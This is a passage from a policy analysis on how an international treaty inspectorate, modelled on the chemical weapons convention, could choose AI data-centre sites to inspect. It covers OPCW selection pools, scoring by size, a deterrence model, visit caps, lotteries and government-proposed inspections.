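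Some countries have much less public evidence than others, so a score that relied on it would catch false declarations more often where companies publish more. Records that every member had to supply, such as electricity bills and customs data, would reduce this bias. For 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling, and an inspectorate could look for similar gaps without relying on operators' declarations.

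### The fault in the OPCW's pools

The OPCW's method of choosing plants to inspect would work badly for compute. The OPCW ranks the unvisited plants within each country and sends most inspections to each country's top third, so a plant of little interest in a small country can end up in that group.

In the example, suppose the top third of sites in States A and B score 24 and the rest average 2. The five sites in each small state score 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The top pool would then contain 150 sites from State A, 83 from State B and two from each small state. Under the OPCW's formulas, about 80 per cent of the pool's visits would go to the small states. A small-state site scoring 3 would be more than eight times as likely to be visited as a State A site scoring 24.

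The pools also become worse at directing inspections to high-scoring plants as inspectors visit more plants. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) forecast that 54 per cent of inspections would go to plants scoring 100 or more. The figure in the OPCW's plan for 2022 was 40 per cent. One likely reason is that inspectors had by then visited many of the high-scoring plants, and those plants had moved to the pool for repeat visits.

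A single worldwide list, with each site's chance of inspection proportional to its score, would remove the fault. A site scoring 24 would have a 33 per cent chance of inspection each year, and a site scoring 3 a 4 per cent chance. But State A would then receive about 58 of the 100 inspections, State B 32 and the other sixty states 10. The CWC's cap would cut State A back to 20 and undo most of the targeting.

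### Whether the largest sites should score highest

The chemical score gives the largest producers no extra weight, probably because their plants are hard to convert. That reason doesn't apply to compute, because a larger cluster can do everything a smaller one can, faster. At 40 per cent of top speed, 1,000 H100s need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, while Colossus 2 would need about half an hour. To rule out such a run at Colossus 2, inspectors would have to account for nearly every hour of the year.

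A site's size is a poor sign of intent. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute is probably not used for frontier AI, the most capable models. The largest sites are also the hardest to keep secret, because satellites can see them and thousands of people help build them. A government that wanted to hide a training run might prefer a site of 5,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites would probably miss.

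For these reasons, factor S rises more slowly than capacity and stops rising above 10,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 would get the same S as a site with 12,000. This would be a serious defect if the score alone decided where inspectors went. The inspectorate would therefore need a separate rule for the very largest sites.

### How many visits it takes to deter

Game theorists have studied the contest between an inspector and a possible cheat since the 1960s, when the question was how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need. In the simplest version, a government gains *G* if it breaks the rules unnoticed and loses *L* if inspectors catch it. Inspectors visit its site in a given year with probability *v*, and recognise the violation with probability *d* if they come. On average, breaking the rules does not pay if

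*vd* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose the government would lose nine times as much from being caught as it stood to gain from a violation. The right-hand side is then 1/10. If inspectors recognise half of the violations at the sites they visit, each site needs a 20 per cent chance of a visit every year. For 1,000 sites, that means 200 inspections a year, twice the budget in the example.

With 100 inspections, the penalty would have to be larger. The next table shows the required penalty as a multiple of the gain under each of the three rules, if inspectors still recognise half of the violations.

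| Rule | State A | State B | The other 60 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to sites | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| In proportion, with the CWC's cap | 44 | 32 | 8 |
| Square-root rule alone | 113 | 82 | 6 |

The cap and the square-root rule therefore make cheating least risky in the states with the most compute.

The gain from cheating probably differs between sites too, since a larger cluster can train a more capable model. If the penalty stays at 9, a site where cheating is worth 1 needs a 20 per cent chance of a visit, a site where it is worth 3 needs a 50 per cent chance, and a site where it is worth 9 needs a visit every year. This is a reason to visit the largest sites every year, even if their owners are no less honest than others.

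The result also depends heavily on *d*, the chance that inspectors recognise a violation when they visit. If they recognised only one in ten, even the site where cheating is worth 1 would need a visit every year. Tamper-proof logs that raised *d* from 10 to 50 per cent would deter cheating as much as making five times as many visits.

The penalty is the least reliable number in the model because nobody can measure it in advance. After the OPCW found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. If a government expects a similar punishment, no affordable number of visits would deter it.

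### A cap, a lottery and guaranteed visits

The main argument for a cap is that the treaty needs the consent of the states with the most compute. State A's legislature may not approve a treaty under which the state receives 58 of the world's 100 inspections a year, each of which puts trade secrets at risk. With a cap, a government can tell its companies the most inspections they can expect. Random selection also helps, because a visit then doesn't imply suspicion and every site still has some chance of being inspected.

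But State A would join mainly to learn about State B. Compared with a proportional draw, the cap cuts State B's visits from 25 to 15, and the square-root rule cuts them to 6. Both states might accept more visits at home in return for more visits to the other. The CWC's limits also do not depend on the size of a site, so a state that put all its compute on one large campus could receive at most two visits a year, the maximum for any single site.

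The argument for visiting all of Epoch's 86 sites every year is that they hold 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. The treaty would list some of them as training clusters and subject them to stricter inspections. A hall of the same size would be unlisted if its owner said it only ran models, though the owner could start training there the same day. But visiting all 86 would use 86 of the inspectorate's 100 visits. Each of the other 914 sites would then have about a 1.5 per cent chance of inspection each year, and a careful cheat would use one of those.

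A mix of fixed visits and a lottery seems better. In the example, suppose inspectors visit the 40 largest sites every year, of which 22 are in State A, ten in State B and eight elsewhere. A lottery among all 1,000 sites decides the other 60 visits, and the CWC's cap applies only to the lottery. The CWC has a precedent for this, since Schedule 2 inspections do not count towards a state's limit for unlisted plants. The lottery would send 20 visits to State A, 15 to State B and 25 to the rest, for totals of 42, 25 and 33. The largest sites have to stay in the lottery, because otherwise a site that inspectors visited in February could expect no further visit until January.

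The relevance score could then weight the lottery among sites within each state, without changing how many visits the state gets. A site in State A scoring 24 would have an 11 per cent chance of inspection each year, and one scoring 2 would have about 1 per cent. Such a large difference makes the score more useful, but it also gives operators more reason to manipulate it. A flatter score would be safer until inspectors had checked the scores against what they found on site.

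### Letting governments propose sites

The CWC lets member states propose plants for inspection, but they have never agreed on a procedure for doing so. Their main concerns were politics and confidentiality, and both would be more serious for compute. A government might propose a site because it had good intelligence, or because it wanted to see inside a competitor's data centre.

One way to limit the damage is to reserve a small, fixed number of visits for proposed sites. Suppose ten of the 100 visits are reserved, and each of the 62 states may propose one site a year, confidentially and with reasons. The inspectorate discards proposals without evidence, draws ten of the rest at random, and makes no more than three visits to any one state. If 20 governments agreed to propose sites in State A, they could expect about three of the ten visits, which is also the limit. State A could not tell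 whose proposal had brought the inspectors, because the sites are drawn at random. The inspectorate could also keep nationals of the proposing state off the team.

Proposals would be most valuable for undeclared sites, because random selection covers only declared ones. Under the CWC, a state can request a challenge inspection of such a site, but none ever has. An AI treaty could add a milder step, in which the inspectorate asks the host government what a building is and may send two people to look. Most such queries would have innocent answers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. They also list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and large hospitals among the sites that draw heavy power around the clock. A government could answer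 a query about any of these with an electricity contract and a short visit, without having been accused of a violation.

States A and B, the two largest holders of compute, would probably want more than one proposal each. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases of its choice in the other's territory. A and B could agree on similar quotas in addition to the common system. Smaller members would benefit from the extra inspections only if they could see the results, which the two rivals might be willing to share only with each other.
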